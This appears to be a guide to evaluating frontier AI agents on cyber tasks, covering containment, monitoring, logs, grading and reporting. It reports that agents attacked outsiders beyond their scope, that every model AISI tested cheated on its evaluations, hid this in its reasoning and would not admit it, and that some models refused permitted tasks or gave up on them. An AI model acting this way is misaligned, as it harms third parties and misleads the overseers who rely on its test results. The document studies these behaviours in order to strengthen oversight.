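Alarms are harder to set because ordinary security software looks for scanning, use of stolen passwords and attempts to exploit flaws, all of which a test agent is supposed to do. Irregular found that existing monitoring tools and most classifiers also flag the agents' permitted attacks. If one run in 10,000 contains a real incident, a monitor that detects every incident and wrongly flags just 1% of the other runs will produce about 100 false alarms for each real one. Somebody has to read hundreds of turns to dismiss each false alarm.

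It is much easier to judge where an agent's traffic goes than whether the agent is attacking or just browsing. In an isolated test, the agent has no legitimate reason to contact an outside address, so any attempt can trigger an alarm and stop the run. Evaluators lose this signal once they allow open internet access, because permitted downloads and forbidden attacks both leave the network. Canaries, which are decoy files or credentials that trigger an alert when used, can help show that the agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't.

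Anthropic's experiments also suggest that evaluators should watch what agents do rather than trust their explanations. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents. But monitors that read the model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated and the actions as causing no real harm.

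#### Why spot checks miss rare incidents

Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Anthropic's first search found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, which is consistent with Irregular's figure.

If incidents occurred in exactly one in 10,000 runs, a random review of 1,000 transcripts would miss every incident about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). Reviewers would need to read about 30,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one. No team can do that by hand in three days, so random review can't replace an alarm that covers every run.

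A low rate per run can still mean a substantial risk per evaluation. If an evaluation had 5,000 runs, each with an independent one in 10,000 chance of an incident, the chance of at least one incident would be 39%. Incidents are not independent, because a faulty scenario can cause several, as happened with the four Opus 4.7 runs. Some evaluations will therefore have almost no risk and others far more than average, which is another reason to check each scenario.

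Incidents also tend to happen late in a run. Irregular's usually came after hundreds of turns, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Someone with the authority to stop the test therefore has to be available overnight. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and give agents short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke. It also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's own safeguards.

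### What evaluators have changed

Some organisations have changed how they work, while others have mainly announced plans.

| Organisation | Changes made or under way | Announced plans |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Disabled the faulty test, reviewed its logs and added safeguards. It is expanding human review and setting up a team to challenge its security assumptions | A clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with customers, and a white paper on best practice |
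| AISI | Tightened internet controls, added real-time monitoring and revised how it designs evaluations | Further security work |
| OpenAI | Stated in August that it would review its approach to outside testing | Rules for approving internet access, isolating tests, monitoring them, stopping them and reporting incidents |
| Anthropic | Added live monitoring and set requirements that outside evaluators must meet before testing unreleased models without cyber safeguards | An independent investigation by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models |

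AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had made its changes. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI had completed the first phase of these changes with support from the NCSC and could resume most evaluations. Its staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. As the pause shows, poor containment may leave a government without its most important tests for weeks while developers continue to release models.

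The new precautions do not prevent every mistake. A router was still misconfigured in the Zero Energy test, but Mathur reports that AISI had kept the internet off, so the agents could not reach outsiders.

Irregular does not appear to have published its white paper by the end of November. Meanwhile, governments have issued two sets of guidance. The American one, from NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, contains ten voluntary practices for training and testing highly capable agents. Before restarting agents after an incident, evaluators should confirm that their monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work, and get senior leaders to accept the remaining risk. A team with a three-day deadline needs to arrange that approval in advance.

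The guidance also defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's policies or controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that those policies can be explicit or implicit. An evaluator therefore can't dismiss an attack on an outsider merely because the prompt didn't forbid it. The guidance also covers near misses and tells organisations to expect agents to find misconfigurations frequently.

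The NIST guidance offers much less to the outsiders whom an agent attacks. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of Mitiga objects that the guidance is written mainly for organisations that train or test agents. He estimates that about half of the roughly 30 cases that AI developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. Mitiga sells security services, so it has an interest in the problem, but the guidance does have this gap. A commissioning body can partly fill it by requiring the contractor to notify affected outsiders promptly and by agreeing beforehand who pays for any damage.

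It should also require the contractor to report faults discovered after the evaluation ends. SC Media's commentary argues that a buyer should be able to find out, months later, whether its runs used a faulty set-up. The contractor can tell the buyer this only if it has recorded which configuration each run used.

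## Transcripts and grading records

A government's access to an unreleased model often ends with the evaluation, but questions about the result may come months later. An official might ask why one attempt counted as a success, or the contractor might discover a fault in the grader. Without access to the model, nobody can rerun the test, so the answer has to come from the records.

### Repeating, recomputing and reconstructing

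Repeating a run means giving the same model the same task again under the same conditions. Recomputing a score means applying a grading or counting rule to existing records. Reconstructing a score means finding out why an attempt received it, based on what the agent did, what the grader saw and whether a person changed the grade.

Suppose the hospital ministry's report lists two successes in the new model's ten attempts to take over the account server. Repeating the ten attempts might well produce one success or three, because chance affects the agent's results. A reviewer can recompute the score by counting the ten stored results again, perhaps leaving out an attempt in which a server crashed, or reconstruct it by reading in the transcripts of the two successes how the agent got in.

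Only repeating an evaluation requires the model. Outsiders often can't repeat one even after the model's public release, because evaluators tend to get special versions. METR (2026), for example, had a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and the model's raw reasoning for its evaluation. Recomputing and reconstructing remain possible as long as somebody keeps complete records.

The table lists the records that each activity needs. The last column gives what Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation software, saves by itself.

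| Record | Repeat | Recompute | Reconstruct | In an Inspect log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model identifier and settings | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scaffold and task versions | Yes | No | Yes | Task version, code version and software packages |
| Environment image (a saved copy of the test machines) | Yes | Only if the grader has to run something on them | Sometimes | The type and configuration, but not the machines |
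| Full transcript | No | Only if the grader reads it | Yes | Yes |
| Token counts | No | For costs and smaller token budgets | Yes | Yes |
| Errors and restarts | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grader version and output | Version only | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the grader's settings, the code version and the scores |
| Human overrides with reasons | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if reviewers use Inspect's editing tools |
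| Excluded attempts | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if evaluators keep every log |
| Script that produced each table | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Evaluators can easily lose the records of attempts they exclude. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists removing incomplete runs as one way to prepare logs for analysis. This makes sense for a working copy, but if evaluators also delete the originals, nobody can later check whether the missing attempts really crashed.

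The transcript has to include everything the tools returned, even error messages. Dubois and colleagues report that error messages in the AgentHarm benchmark contained the name of the benchmark's folder, from which the model could tell that it was being tested. Researchers discovered the problem only later, and a record of the model's own words alone would not have revealed it.

### What Inspect saves

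Inspect writes a log for every task it runs. According to AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the header of each log contains the model's name and settings, the task version, the limits on tokens and time, and the exact version of the code. The log also has an entry for each attempt, with its messages, tool calls, scores, token use, errors and any limit that ended it. Another field records when a different model answered as a fallback, so evaluators can avoid crediting one model with another's work.

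If someone raises the token limit during a run, the log records who raised it, when, and any reason they gave. This makes it harder to give a favoured model more tokens without anyone noticing.

Suppose a reviewer finds that the grader rejected a correct flag because the agent had typed a space after it. The reviewer can change that attempt's score and enter a name and a reason. Inspect then recalculates the averages and keeps the old score beside the new one, as AISI's *Log Files* explains. If the same fault could have affected hundreds of attempts, correcting the grader and rerunning it on the stored attempts is better. Neither repair requires calling the tested model again.

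Recalculating some measures runs code that came with the task, so AISI warns users to allow this only for logs they trust. AISI also says a recent update to Inspect stopped the scoring command from loading a grader file just because a log refers to it. A commissioning body should take the same care when it opens a contractor's logs on government computers.

The logs also have gaps that evaluators need to fill:

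- Inspect notes whether the code had unsaved changes but not what they were, so evaluators should save all changes before the first attempt.
- By default, it keeps the raw exchange with the model's server only for the first few calls and for errors. Evaluators can switch on full logging.
- When evaluators restart an interrupted run, Inspect creates a new log and reuses the finished attempts. A buyer who gets only the newest log may not see what went wrong earlier.

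The editing history helps more with honest mistakes than with fraud, because the person making a change types in the author's name, and anyone with permission to write to the file could replace it. Evaluators can guard against this by giving the client a digital fingerprint of every log on the day testing ends. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file.

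Saving storage space is rarely a good reason to delete logs. They can reach several gigabytes, but AISI reports that recent versions of Inspect shrink them about tenfold for typical agent benchmarks, and by more for long tasks.

### How graders go wrong

Grading by flag takes little effort and gives consistent results, but an agent also passes if it finds a stray copy of the flag or guesses a short one after many tries. Looser grading rules are less reliable. If a grader accepts any answer that contains the right string, an agent can get credit for listing every possibility, or even for writing that the string is not the answer. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) lists both problems among those that transcripts can reveal. Correct work can also fail, for example when the agent breaks in but submits the flag in the wrong format.

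Grading by step gives credit for partial progress, but evaluators can score either the number of steps completed or the furthest step reached. If an agent captures the markers for steps 1 to 5, then finds an unplanned route to step 9, it scores six under the first rule and nine under the second. The log should list the markers the agent captured so that a reader can apply either rule.

**Grading by model** is useful for written attack plans and unusual partial progress, but it can be unreliable when success is rare. Suppose 100 plans include two that would work, and the grader misjudges 5% of both the good and the bad plans. It will accept about seven plans, about five of them bad. A person should check every success that a model grader reports, which takes little time if there are only seven. The grader may also grade the same plan differently on different days, and its developer may retire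 it. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* page lists a statistical framework from July 2025 for measuring how reliable such graders are.

**Grading by a person** works best for a new kind of attack that nobody planned for. But experts are slow and expensive, they disagree, and they may be more generous to a model they expect to do well. Two reviewers can reduce the last two problems by grading separately, without seeing the model's name, and keeping both grades in the record.

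*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which faulty grading made a model look less capable than it was. A scoring bug in METR's software tasks led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, accepted too narrow a range of answers, which led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. The paper recommends that logs include what the grader received, its scoring instructions and its decision. Without these records, a reviewer who notices that a grade looks wrong cannot tell why.

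### AISI's study of 6,390 transcripts

AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, published in October 2025, describes how researchers checked transcripts to see what AI agents had done during cyber tests. AISI had given nine models from two developers ten attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

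They first read failed attempts at ten tasks, looking for software faults and signs that a model could have done better. They then used programs to measure features of every transcript, including length and how often the agent used its tools. Finally, they searched for phrases such as apologies and had another model look for signs that the agent had refused or given up.

The most serious problem was with a model that AISI calls B4. About 30% of its transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of B4's messages in these were refusals. B4 usually entered its refusals in the tool for submitting flags, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The grader marked these attempts as failures, so a reader of the scores would have concluded that B4 lacked the skill.

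Other models had less obvious problems:

- B5's transcripts contained a refusal phrase in 10% of attempts and a warning about the developer's usage policy in 31%.
- B1, B2 and B3 used a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the scaffold told them to keep working without a user's help. On unsolved tasks, they often declared the task impossible or asked for more information.
- A3 and A4 hardly used their reasoning mode, even though AISI had set it to "high".

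AISI did not rerun the tests with these problems fixed, so the study doesn't show how many more tasks the models could have solved. The researchers checked the scanning model's labels only by looking at examples, and that model read only a small share of the transcripts. Even so, the counts of B4's refusals are strong evidence that its score did not fairly measure its ability.

AISI's shorter summary of the study, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, mentions a model that refused in 10% of its attempts but leaves out the 30% rate for B4. If AISI had not also published the full study, readers would not know about the higher rate.

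Scanning 90 failed attempts for one kind of statement cost about £30. At that rate, the same scan of all 6,390 transcripts would cost roughly £2,100, probably less because successful attempts are shorter. That is affordable for a serious evaluation, although attempts with 50 or 100 million tokens would cost more to scan.

### What to read when time is short

Keyword searches are faster and almost free, but they miss a lot. Dubois and colleagues searched cyber test transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. A scanning model handles varied wording better, and UK AISI has worked with the company Meridian Labs on a free tool for this, Inspect Scout. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes using similar tools to find and fix cases of cheating in its own tests.

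People still have to read some transcripts. Dubois and colleagues recommend choosing attempts that are likely to reveal a fault:

- successes that took suspiciously few steps
- attempts that ended at a token limit or after a tool error
- tasks on which the same model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed
- cases in which a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones

When there are only ten attempts on a range, evaluators should examine all of them, but they don't need to read every word. They can start with the five or so turns before and after each step the agent completed, then read the end of each failed attempt.

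Evaluators can also find faulty tasks by reading transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in an airline customer service test had caused evaluators to underestimate by nearly 50% how consistently the best agents succeed. Evaluators can find such faults before a new model arrives by reading transcripts from older models.

### Cheating in cyber tests

An agent can also succeed by cheating, which AISI defines as taking an action that is out of scope or against the rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. The term does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. Common methods include searching the internet for a solution, attacking a system other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

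For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), AISI used a model to monitor cyber attempts. The monitor labelled both individual actions and whole transcripts. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and compared its labels with examples of cheating that people had found. All five tested models tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's chart.

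| Model | Attempts in which AISI detected cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are minimum rates, because the monitor may have missed some cases. The figure for GPT-5.4 has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat.

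The rates include failed attempts to cheat, so they don't show how much cheating would have raised the scores. AISI reads transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations and says it knows of no reported success that a model achieved by cheating. This review is reassuring, though human readers can also miss a clever shortcut.

Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is a poor check, because models did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often doesn't reveal cheating either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of cheating in 40% of cases. Evaluators therefore need records of the agent's actions, including its commands and their results.

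A cheating attempt may be important evidence in a cyber test. An agent that breaks into the grading computer has demonstrated an offensive skill, even though it has not solved the task. Evaluators should mark the task as failed and describe the break-in separately.

AISI warns that this checking delays its results, and that pressure to work fast may leave evaluators too little time for it. A contractor with a three-day deadline should therefore reserve time for reading transcripts.

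### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

How evaluators treat cheating can matter more than anything else in an evaluation. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
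|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

All three estimates come from the same attempts. METR had labelled each cheating attempt, so it could recompute the result without running the model again. If it had saved only passes and failures, readers would have seen one number and not known how much it depended on how cheating was scored.

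Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Counting it as failure could underrate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks without cheating if it had found no shortcut. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative, so the interval for that estimate extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

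If an official had to act on one of these numbers, 11.3 hours would be the most defensible, because only work that METR accepted as legitimate counts toward it. METR does not consider any of the three robust. It instead used the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models.

GPT-5.6 Sol did not stand out in the same way in AISI's cyber tests, where GPT-5.4 had a higher cheating rate. METR thinks the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model that rarely cheats on one benchmark will rarely cheat on another.

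If someone discovers the cheating while evaluators still have access, the evaluators can close the shortcut and run the affected tasks again. This would have been the best way to narrow the gap between METR's estimates.

### One crash and one disputed success

The same problem can decide the outcome of a much smaller test. Suppose the hospital ministry's contractor makes ten attempts with the new model. One is a clear success and seven are clear failures. In another attempt, the server running the range crashes halfway through. In the last, the agent takes over the account server with a password from a setup file that the builder forgot to delete.

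The older model used for comparison has failed every time, so two successes in ten attempts would trigger the warning under the ministry's rule. The decision depends on how the contractor counts the two unclear attempts.

| Crashed attempt | Disputed success | Reported result | Send the warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Failure | 1 of 10 (10%) | No |
| Excluded | Failure | 1 of 9 (11%) | No |
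| Excluded | Excluded | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | No |
| Failure | Success | 2 of 10 (20%) | Yes |
| Excluded | Success | 2 of 9 (22%) | Probably, although the rule assumed ten attempts |
| Rerun, and the agent succeeds | Failure | 2 of 10 (20%) | Yes |
| Rerun, and the agent succeeds | Success | 3 of 10 (30%) | Yes |

The crash is simpler to handle. The agent did not cause it, so the contractor should run a replacement attempt if the model is still available. If it isn't, the contractor should exclude the crashed attempt and report the exclusion, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra's lost attempt on Zero Energy.

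There are good arguments for and against counting the disputed success. Real administrators also leave passwords in forgotten files, and a gang would use any it found. But the ministry wanted to know whether the agent could get through the network without expert help, and the file may have let it skip most of that work.

The transcript can help settle this. If the agent had already gained administrator rights in the office subnet and found the file just before it would have reached the server anyway, the success is fairly convincing. If it found the file in its first few minutes, the attempt provides little evidence that it could carry out the rest of the attack. The contractor should also check whether the agent found the file in other attempts, including those by the older model.

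The cleanest solution is to delete the file and repeat every attempt it affected. If the model is no longer available, the contractor should apply the plan's rule for unintended shortcuts. If the plan has no such rule, the ministry should see both results, which are one of ten and two of ten before any adjustment for the crash. It may reasonably decide to send the warning, since it is more worried about missing a real danger than about a false alarm.

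The contractor can use Inspect to mark the crashed attempt as invalid and to record any change to the disputed score, with a reason for each. A reader who disagrees with either choice can then recompute the result.

### Who should see the transcripts

The strongest argument for publishing full transcripts is that outsiders can find mistakes the evaluators missed. Kirgis and colleagues note that some public leaderboards, including SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench, have begun releasing logs with their scores. Independent tools can already read Inspect's files. *Transect* (2026) analyses them with or without a model, and a converter from the research organisation Transluce imports them into its software and keeps the original scores.

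Publishing everything from a cyber evaluation would often be a mistake. The transcripts may contain working attacks on unpatched flaws. They also contain the tasks and their solutions, so publishing them would make an expensive private test unusable. In its 2025 study, AISI withheld the system prompt, published made-up examples of the task instructions, and removed the names of the models and of some programs.

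Developers also want to protect their secrets. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would cover only confidential information, and that the review did not change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

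Evaluators can choose something between full publication and secrecy:

| What outsiders get | What they can check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A table of attempts, with each score, token count and reason for ending | Whether the reported rate is right, and how it changes under another rule | No way to see whether a success was genuine |
| Redacted excerpts | How the agent achieved the most important successes | The evaluators choose what to show |
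| Supervised reading of the full transcripts on the evaluators' computers | Why any attempt received its score | Slow, and open only to a few trusted reviewers |
| Full transcripts for another government's institute | The same, with the reviewers' own tools | Another place from which secrets could leak |
| Full publication after a delay | Everything | The flaws must have been fixed and the tasks retired |

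Evaluators should publish at least a table of attempts, because it reveals almost nothing that would help an attacker. The table is easy to produce because Inspect can read a short summary of each attempt without loading the full transcript. Evaluators still have to edit the table before publication, because the summaries include the task's instructions and the correct answer, which in a CTF is the flag.

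For results that could lead to an important decision, at least one reviewer from outside the project should also see the full transcripts, because a table of results would not show, for example, that an agent found its password in a forgotten file.

The commissioning body should receive everything, including invalid attempts and earlier versions of edited logs. Irregular argues that organisations should agree on how to share transcripts before an incident happens. They should also agree before an ordinary evaluation, because the developer may object to handing over its model's raw reasoning and three days leave no time to negotiate. The contract should specify who may read the logs, the format and date of delivery, and how long each side must keep its copy.

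## Writing the report

Each claim in an evaluation report needs a result, the set-up that produced it and a stated degree of confidence. For example, "In ten attempts with 100 million tokens each, the model took over our undefended test network once, so it can do this, but we cannot say how often" is better than "The model can attack company networks", which has none of these. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) adds that assessors should connect what they observed to a specific threat and explain how the evidence supports their conclusion about risk.

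### Three versions of the report

A contractor may have to write separate versions of the report for the commissioning body, the developer and the public. There is no common standard for what each should contain, so the table is a suggestion.

| Version | What it needs | What it may omit |
|---|---|---|
| Private report to the commissioning body | The answer to the agreed question, all results, and every fault or dropped test | Nothing that could change the decision. Full transcripts can go in a separate delivery |
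| Developer's copy | Results for the developer's own model, with enough detail to fix a weakness or dispute an error | Private tasks, secret information about threats, other developers' confidential results |
| Public version | The main claims, scores, numbers of attempts, settings, known faults and conflicts of interest | Working attacks, unrepaired flaws, private tasks and trade secrets, with a note that something is missing |

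The developer often sees results first. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two institutes under their earlier names, shared initial findings on o1 with OpenAI before the model's release. Early sharing gives the developer time to point out a wrong setting or strengthen its safeguards.

The public version should state its conclusions with the same confidence as the private report. A government can also distort the public picture by choosing which reports to release. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials ordered CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing while the government carried out the president's executive order. CAISI still published its assessments of two Chinese models in July, so the public learned about their weaknesses while any new findings on unreleased American models stayed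 private.

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI's 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2 is a good template for a short-notice report. It opens with a one-page summary and a statement of its scope, which is the model's capabilities, security and safeguards. Each of the four results sections begins with a box that separates CAISI's overall assessment, its test results and the developer's claims.

The box on overall capabilities shows why this helps. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in capability. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but noted that it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's private software test. The box in the cyber section states that Z.ai published no cyber results, so readers know that CAISI did not leave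 any out.

**Words of confidence.** CAISI uses "probably" for several of its main judgements but does not define it. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are too close to separate on the two software benchmarks. GLM-5.2 leads by 75.3% to 73.6% on one and trails by 41.7% to 43.8% on the other. Between these two models, the judgement about coding therefore depends mostly on cyber tasks, which CAISI counts as coding. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the hard CTFs, and CAISI estimated 32% for DeepSeek. "Probably" seems fair for evidence like this, but one reader may take it to mean 55% and another 95%, which a line giving the intended range would prevent.

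The wording also changes within the document. In the summary, GLM-5.2 "appears potentially more robust" against hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI tested. (Hijacking means planting instructions, for example in an email, that make an agent work for an attacker.) In the section on agent security, GLM-5.2 is "probably more robust" than other open-weight models, a more confident claim about a larger group. Evaluators can avoid such differences by copying each main claim into the summary word for word.

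**Standard errors.** CAISI gives GLM-5.2's CTF score as 39.3 ± 2.9. The 2.9 is the standard error, so the 95% interval is about two standard errors either way, or roughly 34% to 45%. CAISI's charts of benchmark scores show standard errors, but its charts of capability over time show 95% intervals. A reader who misses the labels could think the benchmark scores are about twice as precise as they are.

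**Inference set-up.** CAISI ran a compressed copy of GLM-5.2, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, because Z.ai seems to serve the same version to its users. CAISI also reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks but did not report how closely its own scores matched.

CAISI allowed one million "weighted" tokens per CTF, counting output in full, new input at 23% and total input at 2%. An agent that wrote 400,000 tokens, read 600,000 new ones and processed 23.1 million input tokens in total would reach the limit exactly. The budget is therefore much larger than one million ordinary tokens and can't be compared directly with UK AISI's limits.

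**Safeguard settings.** CAISI states which tests used the American models' system-level safeguards and which did not. It also says that its safeguard results show only how easily someone can misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts, not by altering the model.

#### What a reader cannot reconstruct

The assessment still leaves out details that a reader would need to check its conclusions:

- **The number of attempts per task.** All four measured CTF scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks (GLM-5.2's is 112 of 285), and their standard errors fit one attempt per task. But GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of 30 mathematics problems, which is impossible with one attempt at each.
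- **The scores behind the headline comparisons.** CAISI compares GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 overall and with Opus 4.6 on cyber, but its results table includes neither. Some of the Opus 4.6 scores are in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro from May.
- **The uncertainty of DeepSeek's estimated CTF score.** The 32% has no margin of error. DeepSeek also has no ExploitBench score, and CAISI does not explain why.
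- **Parts of the set-up.** PortBench's tasks are private, and CAISI ran ExploitBench with a feature called AutoNudge that it does not describe.
- **Any check for cheating.** The assessment does not mention whether anyone read the transcripts of successful attempts.

CAISI could have filled most of these gaps with one more page, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

### Caveats and templates

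The o1 report from December 2024 lists its caveats more explicitly. The two institutes warned that they had tested an early version of the model, that their findings were preliminary and partial, and that nobody should treat the results as a judgement on whether o1 was safe to release. They added that their error bars did not cover the effect of using a different agent.

The most useful caveats describe a specific problem and which way it could push the result. For example, the early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its answers. The institutes adapted their agents to help it recover, and warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. They also spent far less on each task than hiring a human expert would have cost, so a larger budget might have revealed more ability.

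The o1 report's warning that it "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities" is less helpful, because the report compares o1 with other models throughout. The American institute found that o1 solved 45% of 40 CTFs, while the best comparison model solved 35%. A reader would learn more from a note that this is a difference of four tasks, which could be due to chance.

A fixed template makes such details harder to forget. The European Commission's tender for the AI Office requires contractors to create a "reference procedure and reporting template" for risk assessments that use the new tests. If the templates shared a core, officials could also compare reports from the different lots.

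Inconsistent reporting is a good reason to standardise reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports from three AI developers with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. The developers included many of the recommended details inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of the reports. *EvalCards* (2025) reviews the literature on poor reporting and also proposes a standard format.

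At short notice, a report template helps most if evaluators fill in the tasks, the scaffold and the scores of older models before the new model arrives. The template should require a reason for every empty field. Its first field should be the question that the client and the contractor agreed on, because a complete form can still describe an irrelevant test.

### Cutting a claim down to size

Suppose a press officer turns CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 have similar cyber capabilities into a headline. The table shows how to narrow the headline's claim step by step, using the CTF results CAISI published for both models.

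| Draft | Remaining problem |
|---|---|
| A free Chinese AI can now hack as well as Claude Opus 4.6. | "Hack" includes phishing and much else that CAISI did not test |
| GLM-5.2 is as good as Opus 4.6 at hard security puzzles. | There are no scores |
| GLM-5.2 solved 39% of 285 hard security puzzles, and Opus 4.6 solved 46%. | The models may have had different tools or budgets, and the gap may be luck |
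| With the same type of agent and the same token budget, GLM-5.2 solved 39% of 285 hard security puzzles and Opus 4.6 solved 46%. Chance could explain the gap, but Opus 4.6 could also be up to 15 percentage points better. | Readers may think that the puzzles represent real attacks |
| The same, followed by "These puzzles do not show whether either model could break into a defended company." | |

The 15 points are the upper end of a range that extends two standard errors either side of the observed seven-point gap. Each score has a standard error of about three points, so the standard error of the difference is about four if the errors are independent. The range therefore runs from about −1 to 15.

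The last draft is longer than the headline but still short enough for a minister to read. CAISI's May evaluation does not state whether Opus 4.6 ran with its system-level safeguards on, so the draft leaves that question open. If the safeguards were on, refusals may have lowered the model's score.

The broader claim that the two models are similar needs its own evidence. CAISI's combined cyber scale supports it, and UK AISI found comparable performance on its own tasks at all four levels of difficulty. UK AISI warned that this result does not predict whether later open-weight models will match the more recent gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. This warning belongs beside the finding, because readers will be tempted to extend the trend.

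### Preliminary results, missing tests and corrections

The word "preliminary" can mean that tests are unfinished, that nobody has checked the results, or only that the science of evaluation is new. The o1 report used it partly in the last sense, while the Kimi K3 assessment was labelled preliminary when the institutes had run only some of their cyber tests. A useful label lists what is missing, which conclusions could change and when the next version is due. For example, it might read, "These results are preliminary. We have completed six of ten range attempts, so the success rate may change. We will send the final results on Friday."

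People who cite a report can easily leave out a label on its title page, such as "preliminary". In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, twice cited the finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. He called the evaluation preliminary only the second time, and did not mention that Kimi K3 had failed to run its own code on any of 41 vulnerabilities. Evaluators can make such omissions less likely by stating what a model attempted and what it achieved in the same sentence.

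The report should list every planned test and explain why any failed or were dropped. CAISI did this in May when it explained why it had left two benchmarks out of its price comparison with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the GLM-5.2 assessment omits ARC-AGI-2, one of the two held-out benchmarks in the May evaluation, without explanation. DeepSeek had done badly on it, so readers would want to know how GLM-5.2 did.

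Khanna raised a similar problem. CAISI had published results on how far earlier Chinese models repeated Communist Party positions, but its latest evaluations no longer included them. Readers can't tell whether CAISI stopped running the test or stopped publishing the results, which one line in the scope section would have made clear.

Evaluators should be just as open about corrections. NIST updated its web page on the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation the day after its release but didn't note what changed. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 8 July but quotes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so somebody edited it after that date. It gives GLM-5.2 an ExploitBench score of 21.4%, while the Kimi K3 assessment, published less than a week later, gives the same model 24%. CAISI may have had a good reason for the difference, such as a change in the set-up, but a reader comparing the two documents needs to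 know it.

NIST's CAISI handled one such change well in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. It had added questions to its test of political censorship, and it warned under the chart that the scores were not directly comparable with those in an earlier report.

A correction should give the date, the old and new values, the reason for the change and its effect on the conclusion. For the hospital ministry, it might read: "On 12 March, we reduced the number of successes from two to one because one attempt used a password left in the network by mistake. The result no longer meets the threshold for a warning." The contractor should send the correction to everyone who received the earlier version and keep that version available.

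### From the DeepSeek report to "American AI dominates"

In September 2025, CAISI published a report on three DeepSeek models. It is 69 pages long, according to *U.S. NIST Report on DeepSeek* (Mireles, 2025). Most people who heard about the report probably relied on NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, in which Lutnick claimed, "The report is clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind."

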